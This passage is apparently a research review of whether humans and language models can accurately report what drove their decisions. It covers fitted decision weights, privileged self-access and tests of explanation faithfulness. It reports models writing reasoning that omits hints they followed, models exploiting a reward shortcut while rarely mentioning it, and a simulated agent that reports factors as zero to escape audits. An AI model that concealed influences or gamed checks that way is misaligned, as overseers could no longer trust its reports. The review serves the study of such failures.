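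These results suggest that people apply the intention principle implicitly. They don't show that people apply the other two explicitly, because someone could judge a case first, then notice that it involved physical contact and offer that as the reason. Cushman and Young (2011) also found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, affect how people represent events in nonmoral terms. Their evidence suggests that the distinctions influence moral judgment through these representations. If so, people might not have a specifically moral rule about side effects to report.

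*Moral dumbfounding* is a related phenomenon in which people maintain that an act is wrong after running out of reasons. In the best-known example, a story used by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, an adult brother and sister secretly have consensual sex and no harm comes of it. Many people still condemn the act after the interviewer has rejected each of their arguments. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, cite such failures to give reasons as a central motivation for the view that moral judgments are intuitive.

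Critics doubt that people in these interviews lack reasons. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues reported that many participants did not believe the assurance that the act was harmless, so harm could still have been their reason. Also, someone who says "incest is wrong" but cannot defend that rule may still have stated exactly the rule behind their judgment.

### Reporting the weights behind 100 choices

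*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reports of what drove their choices with models fitted to each person's choices. Its five studies analysed data from 1,144 people in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to explain someone else's.

Each decider chose between two options 100 times. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another, they were real films with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and deciders had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. Deciders were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it afterwards.

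Morris and colleagues fitted weighted adding, with graded scores on each attribute and weights between −1 and 1. They also considered three shortcuts:

- choosing on the basis of a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts
- considering which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

People can combine some of these shortcuts, which makes six possible methods, including weighted adding. In simulations of deciders with known methods, the analysis identified the correct shortcuts for more than 80–90% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

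After the 100 choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and which direction they preferred. They also read descriptions of the shortcuts and said how well each one matched what they had done.

| | Homes, same set for everyone | Homes, new set for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
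| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average difference between reported and fitted weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Standardised effect of fitted weights on reported weights | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Standardised effect of fitted shortcut use on reported use | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| People who reported the whole method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

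People were good at reporting how much weight they gave each attribute. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, but the results remained strong without these people. The results also remained strong when the analysis left out attributes that people said they had ignored.

People reported their method much less accurately. Those who used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report using it as those who did not, but more than half misreported their use of at least one of the three shortcuts. Errors in identifying the methods probably explain only a small part of this inaccuracy, because the analysis worked well on simulated deciders. They could explain more if many people used a method outside the six.

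About 40% of people used weighted adding without any shortcut, but studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone did. That assumption can make a faithful report look wrong. Suppose a renter compares two homes by counting the features on which each is better, ignoring how large the differences are. An investigator who fits weights to the sizes of those differences may get the renter's weights wrong, and then blame poor self-knowledge when they don't match the renter's report.

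Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. On average, the scientists predicted that 36% of people would report the whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

### Whether deciders know more than observers

A decider could report accurate weights without introspection. Most people know that renters prefer less traffic, and someone who remembers always choosing the larger home can infer that size mattered. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with a decider from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw the decider's options and choices one by one, clicked the same options and then answered the same questions about the decider. Observers earned more money for more accurate answers,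 while deciders did not.

Deciders were still more accurate than observers. Their average correlation was 0.80 for homes, compared with about 0.63 for observers, and 0.57 for films, compared with about 0.32. Deciders were also 24–35% more likely to report the whole method correctly. They met the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set, and did so on a harder test, because these observers saw every choice instead of just a general description.

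The comparison shows that deciders had information that observers lacked, but not that they got it by introspection. A renter might remember hating a small flat and infer that she cared about size. Morris and colleagues found little evidence of this kind of inference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films did not give more accurate reports, and observers were no better at explaining the choices of deciders who were demographically similar to them. But neither result rules out that deciders relied on personal memories or theories about themselves.

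A stronger test would be to change someone's choice process in a way the person could not predict and see whether the report changes accordingly. Researchers have used a similar design on language models by training them to use particular weights in their choices.

People's accuracy in reporting what drove their choices ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the measures the researchers tried reliably predicted who would be accurate, including reasoning ability and questionnaires about how much insight people felt they had.

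### Why the results differ

The stocking study and the weighing study are compatible because they tested different influences. Morris and colleagues asked only about nine labelled attributes shown in a table. They also excluded anyone who chose the same side in more than 80% of trials, to remove inattentive participants, but this would also have removed anyone with a strong preference for the right-hand option. A person could accurately report how much weight she gave to kitchen quality without realising that she tends to choose the option on the right.

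The same people, asked about the same choices, reported their weights much better than their methods. To report a weight, they only had to say how much they cared about something on a list, but to report a method, they had to recognise an abstract description of how they combined the items. Stating a moral principle may be harder still, because people have to produce the description themselves. In the experiments on weights, people were also told in advance to notice how they were choosing, which Nisbett and Wilson had accepted might improve reports.

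The experiments also differ in what they compare the reports with. The early studies used average differences between groups, which are weak evidence of whether any one person's explanation is true. Choice blindness experiments can prove that a particular explanation is false, but only for a choice the person did not make. Fitted weights give a separate standard for each person's real choices. The weights may not describe the actual process, but people's reports would be unlikely to match nine fitted weights this closely if they were unrelated to how people chose.

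A loan officer who has just decided 100 applications can therefore probably give a useful account of how much income and existing debts mattered. Her denial that the order of the files affected her is much less reliable. Her account of the postcode's influence is harder to judge because, although the postcode is printed on the form like the other attributes, Morris and colleagues warn that people may avoid learning about their social biases, or may know about them and not report them. An investigator could show another loan officer the same files and decisions and ask what drove them. If the first officer's account predicts her later decisions no better than the second officer's does, the investigator has little reason to give it special weight.

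## How well language models report their own decision weights

Morris and colleagues had to work with the decision weights their participants already had. With a language model, researchers can choose the decision weights, train the model to use them, and then ask it to report them.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They made up choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They scored an option on each attribute from 0 to 1, according to its position within that attribute's range. The character multiplied each score by its weight, added the results, and chose the option with the higher total.

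Suppose Macbeth's weight is −80 for floor area and 40 for ceiling height. Condo A is smaller than condo B by half the range of floor areas, its ceiling is higher by a quarter of the range of ceiling heights, and the two are otherwise equal. A scores (−80 × −0.5) + (40 × 0.25) = 50 points higher, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The training text never mentioned the weights.

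### Recovering the weights and asking for them

The researchers next had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights behind them by logistic regression:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅))

Each d is the difference between the options on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range, and the regression finds the values of b that best fit the choices. The fitted values of b correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked.

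In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to imagine being Macbeth choosing between two condos and to state its five weights without giving the decision. They averaged ten reports per character.

Random weights matter because common sense cannot predict them. Most buyers want more space, but this Macbeth is as likely to want less. Guesses like those of the observers in the job applicant study would therefore fail here. Keeping the conversations separate also prevented the model from inferring the weights from its earlier choices.

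Fine-tuning might have left some of a model's original preferences in place, and the model could still guess those from common sense. To test this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models the same questions. The original models' answers were almost unrelated to the fitted weights.

| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained characters, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
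| Trained characters, reports from the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same, after training on self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained characters, before training on self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Same, after training on self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The researchers trained the models to self-report by showing them correct reports for half the characters and testing them on the other half, then swapping the halves. This improved the models' reports, making them nearly as accurate as those of the people who had chosen homes.

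For the 100 new, untrained characters, the models had only their ordinary assumptions about what such a person would like. The improvement on these characters shows that the benefit extends beyond planted weights. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, though, because common sense could shape both the choices and the reports. Some of the gain might also come from learning to use the scale, such as giving noise a negative number when quieter is better.

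Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) studied models with no planted weights and no training on self-report. Eight model settings, including versions of GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products with four attributes each, and named the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The named attribute had the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time.

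Near-ties explain some of the mismatches. When Freedman and Toni identified the main attribute from the model's actual choice, the mismatch rate fell from 42% in the closest quarter of cases to 11% in the clearest quarter. They also deleted one attribute at a time in 314 mismatches. Deleting the attribute the regression identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model named. The regression was therefore the better guide to what mattered, but the named attributes often mattered too.

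### Accurate choices before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues used the same kind of characters to study when during training accurate self-reports appear, and what changes inside the model when they do. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of parameters added to each layer. None of the training examples contained a self-report.

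Besides faithfulness, the correlation between reported and fitted weights, they measured *decision performance*, the correlation between fitted and planted weights.

After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 on decision performance but only 0.25 on faithfulness. After 3,000 steps, it scored 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore learn to use a set of weights long before it can state them accurately.

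Atkinson and colleagues chose this training run as the best of 15, partly for its faithfulness. It shows that accurate reports can emerge from training on choices alone, but gives little idea of how often they do. The delay also depends on how the model answers. When the model could write out its reasoning before responding, its reports were comparatively faithful throughout training, though the researchers tested this on only one run.

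In the comparison of sizes, only the largest Qwen3 model began to report its new weights accurately, although every Qwen3 model eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative faithfulness, so their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. An investigator who believed those reports would do worse than one who guessed at random. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that these models store the preferences only in a form that leads the reporting process to wrong answers.

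Google's Gemma-4 models also had to be large to combine strong decisions with faithful reports, and only runs with the 31-billion-parameter version did so. But the delay did not recur. Faithfulness either rose with decision performance or stayed low.

### Where the model stores its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive groups of layers (*ablation*) to find out what changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000. If the preferences sit in particular layers, choices and reports should change when those layers lose their adapter. The layers where removal had an effect were five or six layers earlier in the later, faithful version than in the step-1,000 version. They suggest that the model already has some mechanism for putting information into words, which can use the preferences only if they are available early enough in the computation.

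The researchers tested the idea by restricting where a model could store its preferences. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and when they trained all of them, it did not learn to report faithfully. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports became much more faithful. To check whether this was just the effect of training fewer parameters, they froze the early layers instead, and faithfulness was around zero or negative. This is better evidence than the ablations because the researchers controlled the location of the preferences instead of observing that it had moved.

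### Attribution similarity

If a self-report is grounded, the parts of the model that produce the choice should also help produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues measured this overlap in 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same examples, through a small extra adapter. One started from the unfaithful version at step 1,000 and the other from the faithful version at step 3,000. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well but one scored below 0.3 for faithfulness and the other above 0.9.

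The measurement has three steps:

1. Turn the extra adapter up gradually from off to on while the model makes choices, and estimate how much each part of the adapter contributes to the change in output.
2. Do the same while the model reports its weights.
3. Compare the two lists of contributions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

This *attribution similarity* averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the faithful models, the contributions to choices and to reports both peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but the contributions to choices peaked at layer 49.

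Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them with an intervention. They ranked the adapter's components by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and ran the other task. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

A behavioural check compares a model's reported weights with weights fitted to its choices, so it requires a readable report and enough choices to fit. It also cannot distinguish a grounded report from one that is right for another reason. Attribution similarity addresses that problem directly, and an investigator could calculate it without understanding the report.

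The score is not yet a reliable test of whether a single model is faithful, because scores varied widely within the groups, with standard deviations of 0.26 for the faithful models and 0.10 for the unfaithful ones. If the scores in both groups were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen faithful model would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 82% of the time.

The comparison is also confounded, because all the faithful models started from step 3,000 and all the unfaithful ones from step 1,000. Other effects of the extra training might account for some of the difference. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis, which compared 100 characters within the step-1,000 model. Characters whose weights the model reported more faithfully tended to have higher attribution similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to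 0.38.

### The dispute over privileged access

A report can be grounded even if an outsider could find out everything in it. Anyone with enough of Macbeth's choices can recover his weights by regression, and a second model fine-tuned on the same choices might state them just as well. A model has *privileged access* if it can obtain information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the underlying idea that a model's internal states may already hold information about its own computation, such as intermediate plans.

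In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early case for privileged access. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without producing the answer first. They then trained another model on the same facts about the first model and compared their accuracy. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

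Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally computes its answer and then extracts the relevant feature from it. This would explain why models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. It would also mean that the models could predict their behavior without identifying what caused it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model might predict itself best only because it resembles itself more than any other model does. They tested 21 open models, some differing only in the random numbers that started their training. They asked each model about grammar and likely next words, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the text. Models predicted similar models better, but had no further advantage in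 predicting themselves. The models had not been trained to predict themselves, so the result does not directly refute Binder and colleagues. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that models have special access to their own learned concepts, but that predicting their own answers does not show that they are aware of how they process information.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can report what causes their decisions. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to say whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B got both parts right about itself 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% after. Llama-3.1-8B, after the same training, got both parts right about Qwen 58.1% of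 the time.

| Study | What the models predicted | Model predicting itself | Other model predicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Features of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Features of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama 70B would give in to pressure to change its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of a hint on Qwen3-8B's answer | 83.4% | 58.1% |

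The last two rows address similar questions but support opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state represent. The older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the less similar Qwen3-8B did worse. This supports the similarity objection, because if a closely related model has the same advantage, the access is not exclusive to the model itself.

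Two studies of how models explain more varied behaviour also had conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of itself helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They collected odd responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. One model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how such edits would affect their own responses and each other's. Both improved, but each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

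Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models.

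Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because a model must also represent its own states *as* its own. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but note that the models' reports in that study may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility, because training a model to choose in a certain way may also have trained it to describe itself that way.

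Stored knowledge could still help identify the rule behind a model's decisions if the same stored preferences drive those decisions, but it is harder to tell when they do.

### From planted weights to ordinary decisions

The experiments on planted weights used narrow fine-tuning on thousands of similar choices to teach models the tastes of fictitious characters. A model's ordinary preferences come from much broader training, and it may store them differently. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' general descriptions of themselves with their behaviour on nine public benchmarks. Across twelve models from six companies, more capable models were no better at describing themselves. This is compatible with the effect of size that Atkinson and colleagues found, because their models answered questions about the specific preferences they had learned.

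The planted preferences were also linear, meaning that each attribute added or subtracted points independently of the others. Suppose a bank's model used the same checklist as the loan officer who required both a high income and an address outside the suspect postcode. If the model reported the weights that a regression gives to income and postcode, it would score almost perfectly for faithfulness, but neither the regression nor the report would show that an applicant must meet both conditions.

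## Editing the input to test a language model's stated reason

An investigator can check a language model's stated reason by editing the input and running the model again. For example, if the model rejected a loan application and cited the credit score, the investigator can correct the application's grammar and see whether the model still rejects it. This test needs no access to the model's internals and, unlike a comparison of weights, can check the explanation of a single decision.

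### Influence and mention

The test compares two yes-or-no results: whether changing a factor changes the decision, and whether the explanation mentions that factor.

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the factor changes the decision | Influence disclosed | Influence omitted |
| Changing the factor does not change the decision | Influence wrongly claimed | Factor rightly left out |

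Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, score a model by the correlation between influence and mention over many edits. If a and b are the numbers of cases in the top row, and c and d those in the bottom row, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose 50 of 100 edits change the decision, and the model mentions the edited factor in 40 of those cases and in 20 of the other 50. It discloses 80% of the influences, but the correlation (φ) between mentioning a factor and that factor changing the decision is only 0.41, because the model also cites many factors that made no difference. A model that mentioned every factor would disclose 100% of the influences, but its explanations wouldn't help identify which factors they were.

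An unchanged decision is weaker evidence than a changed one. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has a low income or lives in a particular postcode, and an applicant meets both conditions. Changing only the income or only the postcode leaves the decision the same, because the other factor is enough for a rejection. Each factor therefore looks irrelevant, and a correct explanation that cites both appears to be wrong. Changing both at once would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of factors.

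A decision can also change by chance, so researchers either turn off the model's random choice of words or run each version of the input several times.

### Hints that models follow but do not mention

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this approach to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in prompts biased towards one answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible reasoning for the wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

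*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer that appeared to come from unauthorised access to a system. They counted only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the omissions were not due to a lack of space.

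Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a built-in shortcut that earned full reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to take the shortcut almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

These experiments test whether what influenced the answer appears in the reasoning. To check whether the model used its written steps, researchers run a separate test in which they alter those steps, as Wang and colleagues did with small transformers.

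The 25% and 39% describe models from early 2025 and may not hold for the models of late 2026. Hint tests also suit newer models less well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that these tests depend on a disappearing weakness, because strong models now follow misleading hints less often. Researchers can calculate a disclosure rate only from answers that the hint changed, so the rate becomes less precise as those answers become rarer. If a hint changes 200 answers in 1,000 and the model discloses it in a quarter of those, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If it changes only 10 answers, the margin is about 27 points. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

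### Estimating the effect of a concept

Hints are artificial, and an investigator usually wants to know about the influence of facts already in the question. Katie Matton and colleagues developed a method for testing this in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). One language model reads a question and lists the concepts in it, such as a patient's age or a job candidate's behaviour. It then writes new versions of the question that change one concept at a time. The researchers run the model under study on every version, estimate how much each concept affects its answers, and compare these effects with how often its explanations cite each concept as an influence.

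It is hard to estimate a concept's effect on a single question from only a few runs. Suppose changing the postcode flips the decision in two of five runs on one application, but in only 5% of runs across a hundred similar applications. The true effect on the first application is probably below 40%. Matton and colleagues use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which moves uncertain estimates towards the average for related concepts and questions, and adjusts them most where there is least data.

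In the study, some explanations hid the influence of social stereotypes, and some explanations of medical answers misstated which evidence had affected the answer. Larger models' explanations were not more faithful.

The quality of the edits limits the method. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied it to records of breast cancer patients, some edited records were medically inconsistent. A model might change its answer because a record no longer makes sense, even if the edited concept would not normally matter. The method also changes one concept at a time, so it can miss the influence of two facts when either alone would be enough for the same decision.

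### Supplying the missing fact

Some explanations indicate how they can be tested. For example, if a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, an investigator can add the fact and ask again. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tried this on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

One question gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short profiles of six films and asked which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director had died in 2010. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. The added sentence was false, but the test is still valid because the model's stated reason was only that the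 profile lacked the information.

A switch alone would not prove much, since any new sentence might draw the model's attention to a profile. So Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length, describing the film as a season of Chilean football, and the model kept its original answer. Rastogi then added each sentence to the profile of a film the model had not mentioned, and the model kept its answer both times.

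In the main experiment, Rastogi recorded whether the model chose the rejected option on each question after the named fact was added, and whether it did so after the irrelevant sentence was added. Only questions where the two results differ can distinguish the sentences' effects.

| Models and options | Chose it only with the named fact | Chose it only with the irrelevant sentence | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Corrected p-value |
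|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | 3.57 (1.54–8.26) | 0.021 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.67 (0.61–4.59) | 1.00 |
| First three models, six options | 32 | 15 | 2.13 (1.16–3.94) | 0.149 |

The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second, and the p-values are adjusted for the study's 12 comparisons. In the first part, the named fact had a clear effect, which remained when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. The effect was smaller than an odds ratio of 3.57 might suggest, because the two sentences led to different results on only 32 of about 380 questions. The named fact persuaded the model about 5 percentage points more often than the irrelevant one did.

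Neither of the other parts confirmed the effect after correction, though both pointed in the same direction. The second part had too few informative questions to distinguish a smaller effect from none. All of its models were based on Qwen, so it was also a narrow test of whether the result generalises.

The clearest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence, unconnected to the stated reason, to one of the options. With six options, there were 36 questions where the model switched to the edited option only when Rastogi added the sentence to the rejected option, and 9 where it switched only when he added it to the unmentioned one (corrected p = 0.0008). This is probably because the rejected option was usually the runner-up. Before any edit, the models gave it an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.06 for the unmentioned option, so a smaller disturbance could change the choice.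 Rastogi tried to check this by comparing options with similar starting probabilities, but the result was inconclusive because nearly all the suitable questions came from one model.

An investigator who compared only the two locations could therefore mistake the effect of disturbing a close runner-up for the effect of the missing fact. The comparison at the same location avoids this problem, but the named fact and the irrelevant sentence still differed in how naturally they fitted the profile. Among the one-third of questions where they fitted most similarly, the odds ratio in the first part fell to 2.00, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

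A date of death can also make the rejected film a better answer to the question, in which case switching is a sensible use of new evidence. This does not seem to explain the whole effect, because in the first part the odds ratio was 5.33 on questions where an added date could not have made the rejected film a better answer, and 2.25 on the rest.

The study used a program to find the chosen option in each reply, and an error in that program nearly distorted the results. Rastogi checked the program against replies whose meaning a separate rule could settle. In 17.1% of them, the program had recorded an option the model had just rejected. One reply began with *Nootrukku Nooru* and then ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded the second film as the choice. Uncorrected, the error would have made six of the 12 comparisons statistically significant instead of four.

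About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact reported as missing. Such a complaint can still be faithful if the model overlooked the fact and rejected the option for that reason. When the fact is missing, the complaint is unfaithful if the gap did not affect the decision. Supplying the fact and asking again helps check for this, but the new answer is a separate decision and, as Rastogi accepts, leaves open what caused the first.

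### Predicting decisions from explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will decide similar cases. If a model says it predicted heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, the observer can expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

The experiment covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two recorded features in most of the datasets, and both came from real data, which avoids impossible patients. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure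 is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to 4 to 11 more correct predictions per 100. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied from run to run. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

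An average gain can hide explanations that cause wrong predictions. Suppose observers predict 80 of 100 decisions correctly without explanations and 87 with them, which removes 35% of their errors. The explanations might have corrected seven mistakes and caused none, or corrected 12 and caused five. The difference may not matter to an auditor who wants to know roughly how a model behaves, but it will matter to an applicant whose explanation is one of the five that misled observers.

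In the study, an explanation counted as highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5–15% of cases, and in about 7% for the strongest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that the numbers were equal, so it would not intervene. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved and killed the men. Its explanation implies that it would have continued straight both times.

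Moral dilemmas produced the lowest gain of any dataset, 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. In income prediction, though, misleading explanations were more common when the second case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in race, sex or age. The researchers take this to mean that most failures reflect difficulty in describing how relevant facts were used rather than an attempt to hide prejudice.

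An explanation can also be useful without coming from the process that made the decision. Most of the gain remained when observers instead read an explanation by another company's model, which had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from describing how a capable model would probably treat the case. Nisbett and Wilson's observers could similarly guess what would affect people's judgments.

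The study and the repair test are compatible. If income and postcode are closely related among a bank's applicants, an explanation that wrongly cites income will predict most of the model's decisions. But it will fail on applicants with a high income and a suspect postcode, who are rare in pairs drawn from ordinary data.

### Rewarding accurate explanations

Developers can measure both whether an insertion changes a model's decision and whether the model's explanation mentions it, so they can train the model to make the two match. Cheah and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted a random word into a question, or added a remark such as a teacher's opinion of the answer, and recorded whether the model's decision changed. They used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the insertion when it had changed the decision and left it out when it had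 not. The insertion had changed the decision in half the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would have earned at most half the reward.

The correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on questions like those in training, and reached 0.691 on a new dataset. If errors were equally common in both directions, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that about 83% of explanations were right about whether the insertion mattered.

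Before this, Cheah and colleagues had trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models got much better at answering but still rarely mentioned the influences in their explanations. A model may therefore be able to detect an influence when asked about it but still omit it from its explanation.

The training carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama's correlation for users' remarks was 0.178, and no other combination had a higher one. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which reduces the risk of citing something irrelevant but gives readers less information.

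It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better explanations. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered before training and did not update these records as the models changed. A model could have scored better partly because its decisions had come to match the old records more closely. Cheah and colleagues suggest measuring the insertions' influence again at every step of training.

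Any such reward depends on which factors the developer checks. Each check means running the model again, so it is tempting to spend the budget on the factors the model calls important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that this rewards silence. In their set-up, the model reports a number p between 0 and 1 for how much a factor mattered. The auditor makes n changes to the factor and sees how often the decision flips. If the true rate is Δ, the expected penalty for a checked factor is

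(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term comes from the auditor's sampling error, so even an honest report incurs it. Suppose changing the postcode flips the decision half the time and the auditor makes three changes. If the auditor checks a truthful report of 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.083. If the chance of a check is proportional to the reported value p, a report of 0 is never checked and so never penalized. If the auditor instead picks factors without looking at the report, the expected penalty from a check is 0.083 for a truthful report and 0.333 for a report of 0, so honesty is the better strategy.

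Zhang and colleagues calculated which reports would maximize a simulated agent's score. When the report determined which factors were checked, the agent reported 63% of factors truthfully and the other 37% as zero. Adding a bonus for each checked factor that the agent had reported made it exaggerate factors that did not matter. When 10% of the existing checks were reserved for factors chosen regardless of the report, the agent reported about 98% of factors truthfully.

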